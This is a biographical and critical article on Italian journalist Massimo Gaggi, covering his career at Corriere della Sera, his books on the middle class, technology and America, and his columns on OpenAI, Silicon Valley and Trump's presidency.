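# Massimo Gaggi: career, books and columns of a Corriere della Sera journalist

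## Career at Corriere della Sera and in the United States

Massimo Gaggi is an Italian journalist and author, and a columnist at *Corriere della Sera*, a daily newspaper in Milan. He has been one of its deputy editors, and from 2004 to early 2025 he was its correspondent in the United States. He writes mostly about American politics, the economy and the technology industry. His books cover the decline of the middle class, digital technology and inequality, and America.

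Eugenio Torelli Viollier founded *Corriere* in 1876. It is Italy's most read newspaper, with an average circulation of about 246,000 copies in May 2023, and journalists abroad often call it the country's newspaper of record. Its politics are liberal and centrist, and historically its readers came largely from the industrial and financial circles of Lombardy. Italians who do not follow the American press in English rely on correspondents to select and explain the American events that matter, and few Italian correspondents have as large an audience as *Corriere*'s.

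Two short biographies are the main evidence for the positions Gaggi has held. Taobuk's *Massimo Gaggi* is an undated note from the book festival in Taormina, Sicily, and Consiusa's *Massimo Gaggi* is an older speaker profile from the Council for the United States and Italy. They agree on the outline of his career but omit large parts of it.

### What "deputy editor" means

Both biographies call Gaggi a former deputy editor (*vicedirettore*), and neither lists him as editor-in-chief (*direttore*). English versions of Italian texts can cause confusion by translating *direttore* as "director", as Fondazione Pesenti's *Ferruccio de Bortoli* does for de Bortoli, who ran *Corriere* from 1997 to 2003 and from 2009 to 2015.

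The *Corriere* has several *vicedirettori*, or deputy editors, at once. In April 2015 the board of RCS MediaGroup, the paper's owner, decided to replace de Bortoli with Luciano Fontana, according to ANSA's *Fontana 'to be Corriere della Sera editor-in-chief'* (2015). Fontana soon had six deputies, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. Antonio Polito, who took charge of the Rome newsroom, and Gianpaolo Tucci were new. Venanzio Postiglione, Daniele Manca and Barbara Stefanelli kept their posts, and Stefanelli also became *vicario*, the deputy who stands in for the editor. Federico Fubini returned from *la Repubblica* as *vicedirettore ad personam*, a deputy's title that belongs to the individual and is not tied to a department.

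Fubini was at the same time an *inviato*, a reporter whom the paper sends out on stories, and an *editorialista*, the title Gaggi now holds. An *editorialista* writes signed comment, whereas a correspondent reports the news from a particular place. Since one person can hold several of these titles at once, someone whom a biography calls a columnist may also have been reporting or helping to run the paper.

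The selection process sets the *direttore* well apart from all of them. The publisher designates a candidate and the journalists then vote, but under agreements from 1972 that vote is only advisory, according to Dagospia's *Domani è il giorno della verità per Stefano Barigelli* (2026). In December 2026 the publisher, Urbano Cairo, wanted to move Stefano Barigelli to *Corriere* from the sports daily *La Gazzetta dello Sport*. Cecconi's *Corriere della Sera e il caso Stefano Barigelli* (2026) reported on 5 December that the journalists had rejected him by 87.5 percent and that their union committee had called a strike.

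De Bortoli became deputy editor (*vicedirettore*) in December 1993 and editor (*direttore*) a little more than three years later, according to a 2004 profile in l'Unità. Gaggi's career instead took him to New York and then to the opinion pages.

### Before the United States

Neither biography covers Gaggi's work before *Corriere* or his roles there before he became deputy editor, and neither names an earlier newspaper, a desk or the year he joined. Consiusa describes him as following America's "political and economic affairs", and by 2006 he had published a book on the middle class with Edoardo Narduzzi. This is evidence of his interests by his American years, but it doesn't establish where he trained, whether he started in economic journalism, or which pages he wrote for.

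No comparable account of Gaggi's career is available, which is a little surprising because his colleagues' careers are fairly easy to reconstruct. According to l'Unità, de Bortoli was at a children's paper, *Corriere dei Ragazzi*, in 1973 and moved to *Corriere della Sera* in 1979. He then worked on the economics pages of *L'Europeo* and *Il Sole 24 Ore* before returning to *Corriere* in 1987 as head of the economics desk. According to Link Festival, Giuseppe Sarcina, another *Corriere* correspondent in America, worked at the weekly *Il Mondo* from 1988 to 1994, joined *Corriere* in 1995, was in Brussels from 2003 to 2007, and then ran the paper's economics supplement for two years. De Bortoli's route through the economics desk is not evidence that Gaggi took the same one.

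The deputy editorship is almost as obscure. Taobuk writes that Gaggi "served as deputy editor and United States correspondent from 2004 to early 2025", but he almost certainly did not hold both jobs for that whole period. Consiusa referred to the deputy editorship in the past tense while Gaggi was still in America, in a text that mentions a 2022 book and so dates from that year or later. Blitz Quotidiano named six deputies in 2015, and Gaggi was not among them.

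So he had probably stopped being a deputy editor by 2015. It seems most likely that he stopped before he left for America in 2004, since an ordinary *vicedirettore* helps to run a newsroom in Milan or Rome. A journalist could hold a personal title like Fubini's while reporting from abroad, but Blitz Quotidiano described that status as one previously reserved for another journalist, Massimo Mucchetti, which makes it less likely that Gaggi held it in New York. This is an inference from circumstances, with no start or end date to support it.

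It is also unclear which editor-in-chief Gaggi served under as deputy. Without dates for his time in the post, there is no good reason to prefer de Bortoli to an earlier or later editor. The timing would fit de Bortoli, whose first term ended in May 2003, the year before Gaggi went abroad, and the two men have since appeared in public together. Neither fact shows that de Bortoli appointed him or worked with him as deputy.

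### Two decades as correspondent

The record is firmer from 2004, when Gaggi moved to the United States and worked from New York. He kept the post through at least two changes of editor, de Bortoli's return in 2009 and Fontana's appointment in 2015. The period runs from the end of George W. Bush's first term through the financial crisis, the presidencies of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and the Covid pandemic.

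Gaggi was not *Corriere*'s only United States correspondent during his twenty years covering the country. Sarcina also covered it from 2015 to 2022, first from New York and then from Washington, before returning to Milan in 2023 as a reporter and commentator. Gaggi therefore did not write all of the paper's American coverage in those years, especially not the daily coverage of Washington.

*America Dentro* ("Inside America"), Gaggi's book with Tamara Jadrejcic, shows part of what he did while based in New York. Taobuk's *America on the Brink* describes it as an "essay-reportage" running from Alaska to Appalachia. Laterza, the publisher, lists the contents of what appears to be the same book, with chapters on investment banks, Obama, gun ownership, megachurches, the health care market, and the contrast between a ruined Detroit and a booming North Dakota. The chapters suggest that he worked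 well beyond Manhattan, but they don't show how often he travelled or which trips he made for the newspaper.

### The change in 2025

According to Taobuk's biography of Gaggi, he was correspondent until early 2025, but according to its announcement for a festival event on 20 June 2026, he and Jadrejcic lived in the United States "for twenty years, from 2004 to 2024". Both may be right, since he could have left the country at the end of 2024 and kept the title for some weeks more. Taobuk may also have rounded the stay to twenty years. Early 2025 is the better date for the end of the post, because the biography's date refers specifically to his job.

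Consiusa's profile still places Gaggi "in the United States", probably because it is out of date. The most recent book it lists is from 2022, when he still held the post.

Gaggi's work changed less in early 2025 than his titles imply. His post as a correspondent ended, but he continued the column he was already writing. Consiusa called him a columnist while he was still in America, and he wrote comment as well as reporting on the country for at least the last part of his time there, and perhaps for much longer.

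The biographies do not say why Gaggi's posting in the United States ended, whether the decision was his or the paper's, or who succeeded him. By September 2026, Viviana Mazza was a *Corriere* correspondent in the United States, as the news agency Italpress noted in *L'“America che verrà” dopo Trump nel libro di Viviana Mazza* (2026). The paper has had more than one correspondent there at a time, so her title alone does not show that she replaced Gaggi.

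### Outside the newspaper

Most of Gaggi's documented appearances outside *Corriere* are connected with his books. On 20 March 2018, five days after the publication of *Homo premium*, his book on technology and inequality, he presented it at the Feltrinelli bookshop in Rome's Galleria Alberto Sordi. FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site, announced a panel of de Bortoli, the government minister Carlo Calenda and the business executive Franco Bernabè, with Pietro Del Soldà as moderator. Bernabè later co-wrote *Profeti, oligarchi e spie* ("Prophets, Oligarchs and Spies") with Gaggi.

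The Taobuk event of June 2026 was also built around *America Dentro*, with the title "America on the Brink" and a subtitle about trust, anger and populism. According to Consiusa's profile, the Council for the United States and Italy, which works on relations between the two countries, listed him among its speakers, but the profile gives no conference or date. Neither biography mentions radio or television work.

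## Books on the middle class, technology and America

Gaggi has published at least ten books, five of them with a co-author. The first two came out in 2006, two years after he moved to New York, and the latest in 2026. Taobuk and Consiusa list only some of them. ASERI (2022), a graduate school of the Catholic University in Milan that hosted a launch for one of the books, has a fuller list, with four more titles published between 2006 and 2010.

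| Year | Title | Meaning | Publisher | Co-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | *La fine del ceto medio e la nascita della società low cost* | How the middle class ended and a low-cost society was born | Einaudi | Edoardo Narduzzi |
| 2006 | *Dio, patria, ricchezza* | God, country, wealth | Rizzoli | none |
| 2007 | *Piena disoccupazione* | Full unemployment | Einaudi | Edoardo Narduzzi |
| 2009 | *La valanga* | The avalanche | Laterza | none |
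| 2010 | *L'ultima notizia* | The last news | Rizzoli | Marco Bardazzi |
| 2018 | *Homo premium* | Premium man | Laterza | none |
| 2020 | *Crack America* | Crash America | Solferino | none |
| 2022 | *La scommessa Biden* | The Biden bet | Laterza | none |
| After February 2022 | *Profeti, oligarchi e spie* | Prophets, oligarchs and spies | Feltrinelli | Franco Bernabè |
| 2026 | *America Dentro* | Inside America | Laterza | Tamara Jadrejcic |

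Most of the available descriptions of these books come from publishers, booksellers and event organisers, who had no reason to look for the books' weak points. These descriptions are still reliable on what each book is about.

### The low-cost society

In *La fine del ceto medio*, Gaggi and Narduzzi argued that the Western middle class was losing the conditions that had created it. According to the bookseller Libreria Coletti's description, they followed the class from the mercantile revolution to globalisation. They thought its typical member, a cautious consumer who avoided risk and could hand middle-class values on to the next generation, was disappearing.

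Western factories were in crisis while enormous new retail chains were selling cheaply to everyone. "Low cost", which began as a way of pricing goods, was becoming a system. New middle classes were growing in China, Brazil, South Africa and Russia. The traditional middle class in the West was meanwhile losing its welfare privileges under a new social contract, which Libreria Coletti summarises as a minimal state and low-cost welfare.

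In the low-cost society, low prices therefore partly compensate households for less secure jobs and pensions. These households can still buy cheap clothes and flights, so their standard of living falls by less than their income would suggest. But low prices for goods don't replace public services that the state has cut back, or give people the security to plan for their children.

A review of Ardeni's work on Italian social classes, reproduced by Laterza, reports that the middle class has grown rather than disappeared, although its wealth has eroded and its expectations have narrowed. The reviewer cites the 1980 Turin march, in which Fiat's white-collar staff demonstrated against striking workers, as a sign of how far apart the two groups once were. Ardeni finds them increasingly alike because both have had to give up collective bargaining and state protection and negotiate individually.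 He attributes precarious work to globalisation, along with the end of the "protected" middle class in the public and private sectors.

Gaggi and Narduzzi were fairly accurate about the Italian middle class's security but largely wrong about its size. The class lost much of its protection but did not vanish, so their title is an exaggeration.

### America and the crash, 2006 to 2010

Gaggi's *Dio, patria, ricchezza*, a 216-page paperback about battles for political and economic power in the United States, appeared in October 2006. The bookseller describes it as a set of stories about unrestrained competition, in which whoever eliminates the opponent wins. Microsoft fights Google, Pepsi fights Coca-Cola, and creationists, backed by George W. Bush and the Republicans, fight evolutionists. The bookseller also presents Enron's collapse as only a small part of a larger problem. Citibank, repeatedly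 in trouble over financial scandals, sends its managers to ethics classes. Politicians support the food industry's lobbies while public campaigns target childhood obesity, and millions of people have no health cover.

Gaggi was already writing about technology in 2006. He covered the anti-terrorism laws passed after 2001 and the tools that came with them, including microchips under the skin, documents readable at a distance and company badges that locate employees at work. He described a loss of privacy that in principle affected everyone, but by 2018 he was writing about privacy as something the rich could buy.

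Narduzzi and Gaggi published their second book together, *Piena disoccupazione*, in 2007. Its title reverses the phrase "full employment". *La valanga* (2009) covered how the American crisis became a global recession. *L'ultima notizia* (2010), written with Bardazzi, covered the newspaper industry's move from "paper empires" to a "glass age", in the words of its subtitle. ASERI confirms the publishers and dates of all three books.

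### *Homo premium*

Gaggi's next book, *Homo premium* (Laterza, 2018), came eight years later. Subtitled "How technology divides us", it has 158 pages after the introduction. Its catalogue subjects are technological unemployment, employment forecasting and the effect of innovation on the supply of labour. According to FIRSTonline's summary, the book argues that the digital revolution produces a privileged elite and dramatically impoverished masses.

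The chapter order in the full table of contents, reproduced by the bookseller IBS, gives a good idea of how Gaggi built his case. He opens with "Vonnegut's prophecy", almost certainly a reference to Kurt Vonnegut's 1952 novel *Player Piano*. Another book on automation, from Einaudi, describes the novel's plot as one in which a supercomputer called Epicac XIV makes all the decisions and the engineers have become its humble servants.

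The introduction ends with a pun that pairs John Maynard Keynes with *i pronipoti*, "the great-grandchildren". In a 1930 essay on the economic prospects of his generation's grandchildren, Keynes predicted that people would eventually work about fifteen hours a week. *I pronipoti* is also the Italian title of *The Jetsons*, the American cartoon about a family of the future with a robot maid. Gaggi returns to it at the end of the second chapter, under a heading about robots bringing less work and more comfort, which adds that this is only a cartoon.

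**Silicon Valley and monopoly.** The first two chapters explain why he doubted the cartoon. They start with the technology industry's loss of innocence, covering Facebook's "horrible year", the return of trade unions and the regrets of Twitter co-founder Evan Williams, who had believed he was giving people freedom. They then turn to monopoly. One heading, "Long live monopoly, competition is stuff for losers", echoes a slogan of the investor Peter Thiel and is plainly not Gaggi's own opinion. Two years later, in *Crack America*, he wrote of a liberal capitalism that had degenerated into monopolies and oligopolies, "also technological" ones.

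Monopoly matters to the argument because automation does not by itself make a society more unequal. If many firms adopt the same machines and compete, much of the saving reaches customers as lower prices, but if a handful of firms control the technology, their owners can keep most of it. The remedy recommended in one heading is to dismantle the companies' "culture of overbearing" rather than break them up, though it is hard to see how a regulator could do that without at least threatening a breakup.

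The third chapter, on artificial intelligence, is one of the two longest, at nineteen pages. Gaggi discusses benefits as well as dangers. He covers machines that help old people, treatments fitted to the individual patient, precision farming, a computer that detects cancer, and algorithms in the courts and in war. He also considers the possibility that an algorithm is "conservative". He was writing more than four years before ChatGPT, when the striking examples were programs that each did one thing, such as the one that had learned to bluff.

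The next three chapters, more than a quarter of the book, are about jobs. Gaggi contrasts two well-known positions. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google in China, would leave work that requires creativity and empathy to people and the rest to machines. Robert Gordon, an American economist, holds that the century of great inventions is over.

Gordon's view is the hardest to reconcile with the book's thesis. If digital technology is less transformative than electricity or the combustion engine was, it should raise productivity and displace workers slowly, and some other cause would have to explain most of the growth in inequality. Lee's division is also harder to defend in 2026, because language and image models now write and draw, and creative work has proved less protected from automation than it seemed in 2018.

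Gaggi also looked at the jobs that technology was creating. He described the sharing economy as both innovative and "fraudulent", with Uber going from a model company to a "factory of scandals", and compiled an atlas of new occupations, from data scientist to garbage designer. These jobs matter to his forecast because FIRSTonline lists underpaid and precarious work, alongside unemployment, as a source of the new poverty, so a country with plenty of jobs could still fit his description.

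The book takes its title from a question in the seventh chapter, "*Homo Deus* or *Homo premium*?" Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* had imagined people using technology to acquire almost divine powers. Gaggi starts at 96th Street in Manhattan, the traditional border between the wealthy Upper East Side and East Harlem, and moves on to food, genetics and information. He presents genomics as the last frontier of the "enhanced" human being, and writes in another heading that privacy and cybersecurity also "become a luxury".

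This is the most original part of the book. Most arguments about automation and inequality concern wages, but Gaggi extended the division to what people can buy with them. A gap in health or security is harder to close later than a gap in pay; for example, people who could not afford to protect their data cannot make it private again once they have the money.

The eighth chapter is about blockchain, the shared digital ledger technology behind Bitcoin. Gaggi asked whether it was a promise or an illusion for those "on the other shore", where he placed Italy, among countries that would sell their data to get by. He considered blockchain as a way to fight monopolies but noted that, for the time being, it was increasing inequality. The book gives blockchain as many pages as artificial intelligence, a choice that has dated more than any other in the book.

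Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, occupies about four pages of the ninth chapter. The heading is a question about whether it could be an answer to "techno-unemployment", and the chapter's title is a joke, "Stop technology: I want to get off (with a guaranteed wage)". Neither shows whether Gaggi supported or opposed the idea.

Gaggi's own diagnosis suggests that basic income would help people who had lost their wages but leave the monopolies in place, and that a modest payment would not buy the genetic medicine or the protected data described in chapter seven. He then turns to politicians who have no answers to technology. The last chapter extends the problem to democracy, with passages on millennials for whom democracy is becoming optional, "datacracy" and the prospect of Mark Zuckerberg as a "premium" president.

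### From low cost to premium

The 2018 book can reasonably be read as a sequel to the one from 2006, with the focus moving from "low cost" to "premium". In both, a broad middle class gives way to a society where most people live a low-cost version of life. In 2018 Gaggi looked more closely at the people who get the expensive version.

But the 2006 book attributes the pressure mainly to globalisation, retail chains and a retreating state, while the 2018 book attributes it to software and the few companies that own it. In the earlier account, some of what the West lost went to new middle classes elsewhere. In the later one, no other country is sure to gain, except perhaps China, whose progress in artificial intelligence Gaggi discussed through the warnings of the political analyst Ian Bremmer.

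The threat had also moved up the social scale. Factory closures hurt industrial workers first, and lawyers and accountants could see the low-cost society as other people's misfortune or as a source of cheap flights. If artificial intelligence can do part of their work, the professions lose the position that had set them apart. This makes the 2018 thesis harsher than the earlier one, and it needs stronger evidence.

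### The forecast about professional jobs

FIRSTonline listed analysts, doctors, accountants, travel agents, journalists and lawyers as the occupations at risk. It said that artificial intelligence was spreading into these occupations after robots had replaced manual workers, and that it would "probably" begin a new period of inequality. The Einaudi book on automation describes the same concern as Gaggi and attributes it to the world's best economists. Its list of occupations is very similar, with university professors in place of accountants and travel agents.

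Employment totals are a poor test of a forecast like this, because a fall in office jobs could result from AI, higher interest rates or a correction after years of heavy hiring.

A profession can also shrink without machines replacing anyone who already works in it. An accountancy firm can recruit fewer graduates without dismissing any accountants, and the people it would have hired lose out. Some of them may well end up in the precarious work that Gaggi described, and a count of jobs would still include them.

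A total for all white-collar work would also be a poor measure of his six professions, which were never equally exposed to technology. Travel agents had been losing customers to booking websites long before 2018. Doctors are the weakest entry on the list, because a program that finds a tumour on a scan takes over only one of a doctor's many tasks. Gaggi himself counted cancer detection among the wonders of artificial intelligence.

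Gaggi's safest claim is that artificial intelligence would spread into office and professional work, since language models now do some of the writing and analysis in these jobs. The claim about impoverished masses is much bigger because it depends on how many people lose work, what they find instead and who keeps the savings, none of which can be inferred from a program's ability to do a task.

### *Crack America* and *La scommessa Biden*

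Gaggi returned to the United States as his main subject in *Crack America*. Solferino, the book imprint of *Corriere*'s owner, published it in 2020, during the pandemic and before that November's presidential election. Calabrò's review in *America oggi*, which appeared on 9 July in a local newspaper in Monza, describes the book's argument as a loop. American decline worsened the hardship of much of the middle class, especially the white middle class. This set off the protest that elected Donald Trump, whose decisions then deepened the crisis.

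Gaggi wrote that social mobility had stopped and the American dream was becoming "a mirage". He cited racial conflict, environmental problems and the gap between cosmopolitan cities and the "deep America" of the Midwest and parts of the South. He blamed Trump for underestimating and mishandling Covid-19, and thought trade disputes with China and Europe worsened the outlook. But he did not think decline was inevitable, because the country still had reserves, though partly depleted, with which to restart liberal capitalism.

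Calabrò called the book excellent reportage, dense with facts and well documented, and raised no objection to it. But his article also reviews a book by the historian Massimo Teodori that suggests one. Teodori put more weight on Trump's improvised and extremist politics, and looked for the remedy in checks and balances and the Bill of Rights. If Teodori was right, a change of president would repair much of the damage, whereas Gaggi's argument implies that stalled mobility would keep producing angry voters whoever held office.

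*La scommessa Biden* was published in 2022, according to *kamala or donald bibliografia*, a University of Padua library reading list. ASERI held the book's launch on 3 February 2022, with the publisher Giuseppe Laterza present. The launch announcement describes Gaggi as the book's editor, but the reading list and Consiusa both list him as its author.

The book is about why a superpower chose an elderly leader "without charisma" and with a contradictory political past. According to ASERI, Gaggi saw Joe Biden as a kind of last resort for American democracy, who had to revive a country in slow decline and reinvent a left in crisis. Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, and Trump won it. The economic account in *Crack America* explains that outcome more easily than any theory that Trump's 2016 win was an accident.

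### Bernabè and *America Dentro*

Franco Bernabè, who wrote *Profeti, oligarchi e spie* with Gaggi, had run the energy company Eni and Telecom Italia, so he knew large technology businesses first-hand. Taobuk lists Feltrinelli as the publisher but gives no year. The book very probably came out after February 2022, since it is missing from the list ASERI published that month. There is no record of how the two men divided the work.

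*America Dentro*, written with Jadrejcic, returns to the subject of *Crack America* after Trump's second victory. Taobuk summarises it as the portrait of a country that no longer believes in its institutions or trusts its elites, with an "authoritarian drift" shaking its democracy. The emphasis has changed since 2020, when the focus was on the middle class and its stalled prospects. According to Laterza's table of contents, the second-to-last chapter is about whether artificial intelligence will serve humanity or bring "techno-Caesarism", and the last is about Trump's "imperial presidency".

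## Newspaper writing on American politics, Silicon Valley and AI

Gaggi's newspaper columns are short. He usually devotes most of a column to recent events and gives his own judgement near the end. Watching America, a site that translates foreign commentary on the United States, has several of them in English. The translations contain errors, at least one of which reverses his meaning, so the Italian texts are more reliable.

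### OpenAI and self-regulation

The worst of these errors is in the English version of *The 2 Faces of Artificial Intelligence* (Gaggi, 2023), a column on OpenAI from 9 February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Gaggi wrote in Italian that OpenAI's founders wanted to direct their research towards social benefit instead of maximum profit, but in the English version they plan to pursue both. The column depends on that contrast because it is about a company that tried to escape commercial pressure and couldn't.

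His account begins in 2015 at the Rosewood Hotel in Silicon Valley, where a group of entrepreneurs, initially including Elon Musk, set up OpenAI as a non-profit foundation. They wanted to avoid following Google from the slogan "Don't be evil" to ruthless Wall Street capitalism. OpenAI barred licensees from using its software to influence elections or to investigate people's access to credit, jobs and essential services. But philanthropy could not fund such complex research, and giving the code away limited the company's prospects. Microsoft invested, and OpenAI added a commercial company alongside the foundation.

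In 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, with restrictions meant to prevent disinformation and pornography. Less scrupulous start-ups released similar software without limits, and many artists preferred it. Altman then launched ChatGPT to regain the lead. Disinformation experts who tested it said it could multiply conspiracy theories and make them more believable. Gaggi took this as further proof that self-regulation is not enough, even when it is sincere and determined, as he believed Altman's was.

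Nearly all of this is reporting, but Gaggi's account of Altman's motive for launching ChatGPT is his own interpretation, since he quotes nobody from OpenAI on it. His general conclusion is also interpretation.

One company's history can prove that sincere self-regulation sometimes fails, but not that it always does or that a law would have worked better. The DALL-E 2 episode is still stronger evidence than a single anecdote usually is, because nothing in it is peculiar to OpenAI. Any company that restricts its product risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds them all removes that disadvantage, at least in the country that passes it. The ChatGPT example is weaker because the experts were describing a harm they expected, and because people who get round a company's precautions might get round a legal requirement too.

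Gaggi wrote about OpenAI again on 23 November 2023, after its board had dismissed Altman and he had returned victorious. *AI, Misplaced Genius and the 3rd Utopia* (Gaggi, 2023) placed the company at the end of a series of digital illusions. The first was the internet democracy that John Perry Barlow proclaimed in his 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. The second was the belief at Google and Facebook that search engines and social networks would make people better. The "third utopia" was Altman's promise to develop AI for all humanity, without outside rules, in a company with no shareholders or profits. The translator rendered AI without outside rules as "unsupervised artificial intelligence", which loses the reference to regulation.

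Gaggi thought the chaos at OpenAI had already settled the matter, although the new board had yet to investigate whether the company had betrayed its ethical commitments. The facts fit a narrower conclusion at least as well, that a charitable board has little control over a company whose staff can walk out and take most of its value with them. The old board did use its power to remove the chief executive, but it lost because, as Gaggi wrote, OpenAI would have been an empty shell without him. Gaggi also had little sympathy for the board members and complained of the "ideological rigidities" of their philosophy, effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

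By 24 May 2024 Gaggi had stopped giving Altman the benefit of the doubt. In *Artificial Intelligence Runs outside the Rules*, Gaggi (2024) opened with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had twice refused to lend OpenAI her voice and then heard one very like it in the company's digital assistant. He included OpenAI's defence that it had hired another actress before approaching Johansson, but still stated as fact that the voice was an attempt to imitate hers. His main evidence was that Altman had posted one word at the launch, "Her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI. The post is embarrassing for Altman, but it doesn't establish how OpenAI chose the voice.

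The rest of the column has better evidence. Gaggi cited a *New York Times* investigation reporting that OpenAI had transcribed a million hours of YouTube videos to train its models (the column's English version has "millions"). Departing scientists had to sign agreements to keep silent for life or lose much of the money the company owed them. OpenAI was also breaking up its Superalignment team, 20 scientists it had assembled ten months earlier to work on safety. Gaggi wrote that Altman increasingly resembled Mark Zuckerberg, and that the public should no longer regard AI's pioneers as statesmen, although they have more power than many countries' leaders.

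This judgement undermines his 2023 argument that even sincere self-regulation fails, for which OpenAI was his main example. If Altman dropped his safeguards because he no longer cared about them, OpenAI shows only that half-hearted self-regulation fails, which hardly anyone would dispute. Gaggi could reply that money and competition weakened Altman's sincerity. He came close to saying this when he allowed that the change was perhaps inevitable, but he didn't develop the point.

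In February 2026 American military officials gave Anthropic, a rival AI company, a deadline to bend its ethical policies or risk damage to its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly stated what the company would not accept 24 hours before the deadline, according to *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026). So a company can defend its own limits even when that may be expensive. But the pressure came from a government, and Gaggi's preference for outside rules makes most sense if governments want stricter limits than companies do.

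Companies have continued to make voluntary promises, including the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, now largely accepts Gaggi's conclusion. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes beyond voluntary promises and calls for legislation, with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

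### Technology leaders and Trump

On 9 January 2025, eleven days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, *Corriere* published Gaggi's column *Silicon Valley, i big in ginocchio da Donald* ("Silicon Valley's leaders on their knees before Donald"). Gaggi (2025) compared them to the Magi, travelling to Mar-a-Lago with gifts for the new president. Zuckerberg had even abolished fact-checking on his social networks, following the rules of Musk's X.

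Gaggi wrote that tech leaders had considered politics irrelevant for decades. Bill Gates went from treating it with contempt to practicing diplomacy when Microsoft had its first antitrust troubles, and Facebook and Google later opened offices in Washington and built well-funded lobbying operations. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg on live television about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Everyone agreed that regulation was indispensable, but no law followed.

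Gaggi gave several reasons for the change. Jeff Bezos feared reprisals and wanted contracts for his space company, Blue Origin. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if Zuckerberg used his social networks to help Kamala Harris, and Biden's regulators had threatened to break up Google. Gaggi also wondered whether the other executives feared Musk more than they feared Trump.

He then suggested a deeper motive. The executives "probably" thought that AI would transform politics as it had transformed production and communication, and they wanted to help steer, with JD Vance as a vigorous but closely watched helmsman. Gaggi was right to write "probably", because fear and government contracts are enough to explain the visits, and the column gives no evidence that people as different as Bezos and Zuckerberg share a theory of government.

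The column is more convincing on the consequences. If companies succeed because they are close to political power, the American economy loses the competition and efficiency it depends on. Gaggi linked this danger to Thiel, who defends "creative monopolies" and considers competition in expensive, advanced technologies wasteful.

The other consequence was for public information. Politicians had failed to act, so the only limits on social media were the companies' own rules. Gaggi called these rules often questionable but said they at least reflected a need to filter out slander, hatred and obvious falsehoods. He thought Zuckerberg's decision had ended fact-checking in the United States for good. He expected it to increase Trump's control over information and to cause conflict with the European Union, which does regulate the web by law.

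Zuckerberg's reversal is better evidence against relying on self-regulation than anything in the OpenAI columns. A company can cancel a voluntary rule as easily as it adopted it, and Zuckerberg dropped this one just before a new president took office, so the argument doesn't depend on judging anyone's sincerity. Gaggi's regret at the loss also shows that he did not consider internal rules worthless.

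Gaggi's short book about Musk, whom the column called an aspiring co-president, soon followed. *Corriere* gave away *Chi è veramente Musk* ("Who Musk really is") with the newspaper on 1 April 2025, according to *Davvero il governo italiano può fidarsi di Elon Musk*, an article on the Italian website MOW. The article recommended the book alongside Walter Isaacson's biography of more than 700 pages.

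In *US 2028*, a column of 4 June, Gaggi (2026) thought the real contest to inherit Trump's movement was between techno-oligarchs such as Thiel and Musk and Christian nationalists who want biblical precepts to come before human laws. Most people were wondering whether Trump would choose Vance or Marco Rubio. Gaggi relied on *Dentro la testa di Trump* ("Inside Trump's Head"), a book by Mattia Ferraresi about the thinkers and subcultures on the American right. One of these thinkers, Curtis Yarvin, considers American democracy a failed experiment. He would replace it with an absolute monarch who governs like a chief executive and relies on an AI that will lead humanity into a post-human world. On the religious side, the pastor Douglas Wilson promotes an evangelical theocracy.

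Gaggi expected readers to find all this extreme but marginal, so he listed powerful admirers of both men. Yarvin's followers include Vance and Michael Anton, whom Trump chose to direct foreign policy planning. Wilson's admirers include Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, and Russell Vought, the budget director. The list is a good reason to take the ideas seriously. But officials often admire writers whose programmes they never try to carry out, and Gaggi did not name a policy that came from Yarvin or Wilson. The two camps are also less separate than his title suggests, since followers of both work in the same administration.

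### Trump's second term

In the June column, Gaggi also criticised the left, calling its situation depressing, with no charismatic leader and programmes full of unrealistic promises. He thought the Republicans would probably lose the midterm elections, and they did lose in November.

Five weeks later, Gaggi (2026) turned to Trump's own mistakes in *Trump's Miscalculations*, a column of 11 July that covered tariffs, the treatment of NATO allies, the Trump family's enrichment and the war with Iran. He traced these mistakes to a belief from Trump's business career that one side in a deal wins only if the other loses.

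Trump thought this way in his first term too, so the habit can't explain why the second has done more damage. Gaggi therefore looked for what had changed. He writes that the world was calmer before 2020, when Russia had stopped after taking Crimea and tensions in the Middle East seemed manageable. Trump then came back convinced that his power had no limits, and he filled every important position with yes-men. Nobody was left to correct him when he attacked Iran's religious leadership, an attack that strengthened the Revolutionary Guards, the most violent wing of the regime. This is the most careful reasoning in Gaggi's recent columns, because he tests his first explanation against an earlier period and adds to it when it falls short.

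He is also fair to Trump on some points. He writes that tariffs pushed up prices but did not set off the feared inflation, and that there is no proof Trump had relations with underage girls in the Jeffrey Epstein case. He gives no evidence for other claims, such as that Trump never reads a document. He also writes that high prices have eroded the real income of much of America, while inflation is only slightly higher than in previous years. Both could be true if wages lagged behind, but he gives no figures.

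Gaggi ended the column by saying he feared that Trump, sensing defeat, would try to remove the remaining safeguards of American democracy. He pointed to the elimination of a bipartisan election commission and to Trump's new personal lawyers, who he thought were ready to sue a Justice Department that Trump had already "militarised". Trump would then control both sides of a civil case. Gaggi presented this as a risk, and his evidence supports no stronger claim.

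### Benanti and computational power

On 19 June 2026, *Corriere* printed a more theoretical piece by Gaggi, a review of Paolo Benanti's book *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"). The book is about what Benanti calls computational power. Benanti is a Franciscan friar with an engineering background who teaches the ethics of technology. He advised Pope Francis on the subject and chairs an Italian government commission on AI and journalism.

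In *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, Gaggi (2026) quotes passages in which Benanti argues that power used to be visible in monarchs, states and institutions. Computational power, he says, has no body and is everywhere, in networks and algorithms, where it shapes people's opinions, habits and even their identity. Benanti also contrasts IBM's mainframe computers, which controlled only the operations of companies and governments, with today's platforms, which control basic parts of daily life for billions of people. He wants politicians to put ethics "in the heart of every algorithm".

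Gaggi adopted much of this as his own view. He opened the review by stating, without attributing the idea to Benanti, that the digital world is a new form of power, less visible than the old ones and therefore more penetrating. Otherwise, he praised the author, described the book's structure and linked the book to a recent speech in which Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, called for moral awareness and rules for AI. He raised no objection to the book. Laterza published both the book and Gaggi's own *America Dentro* in the same year.

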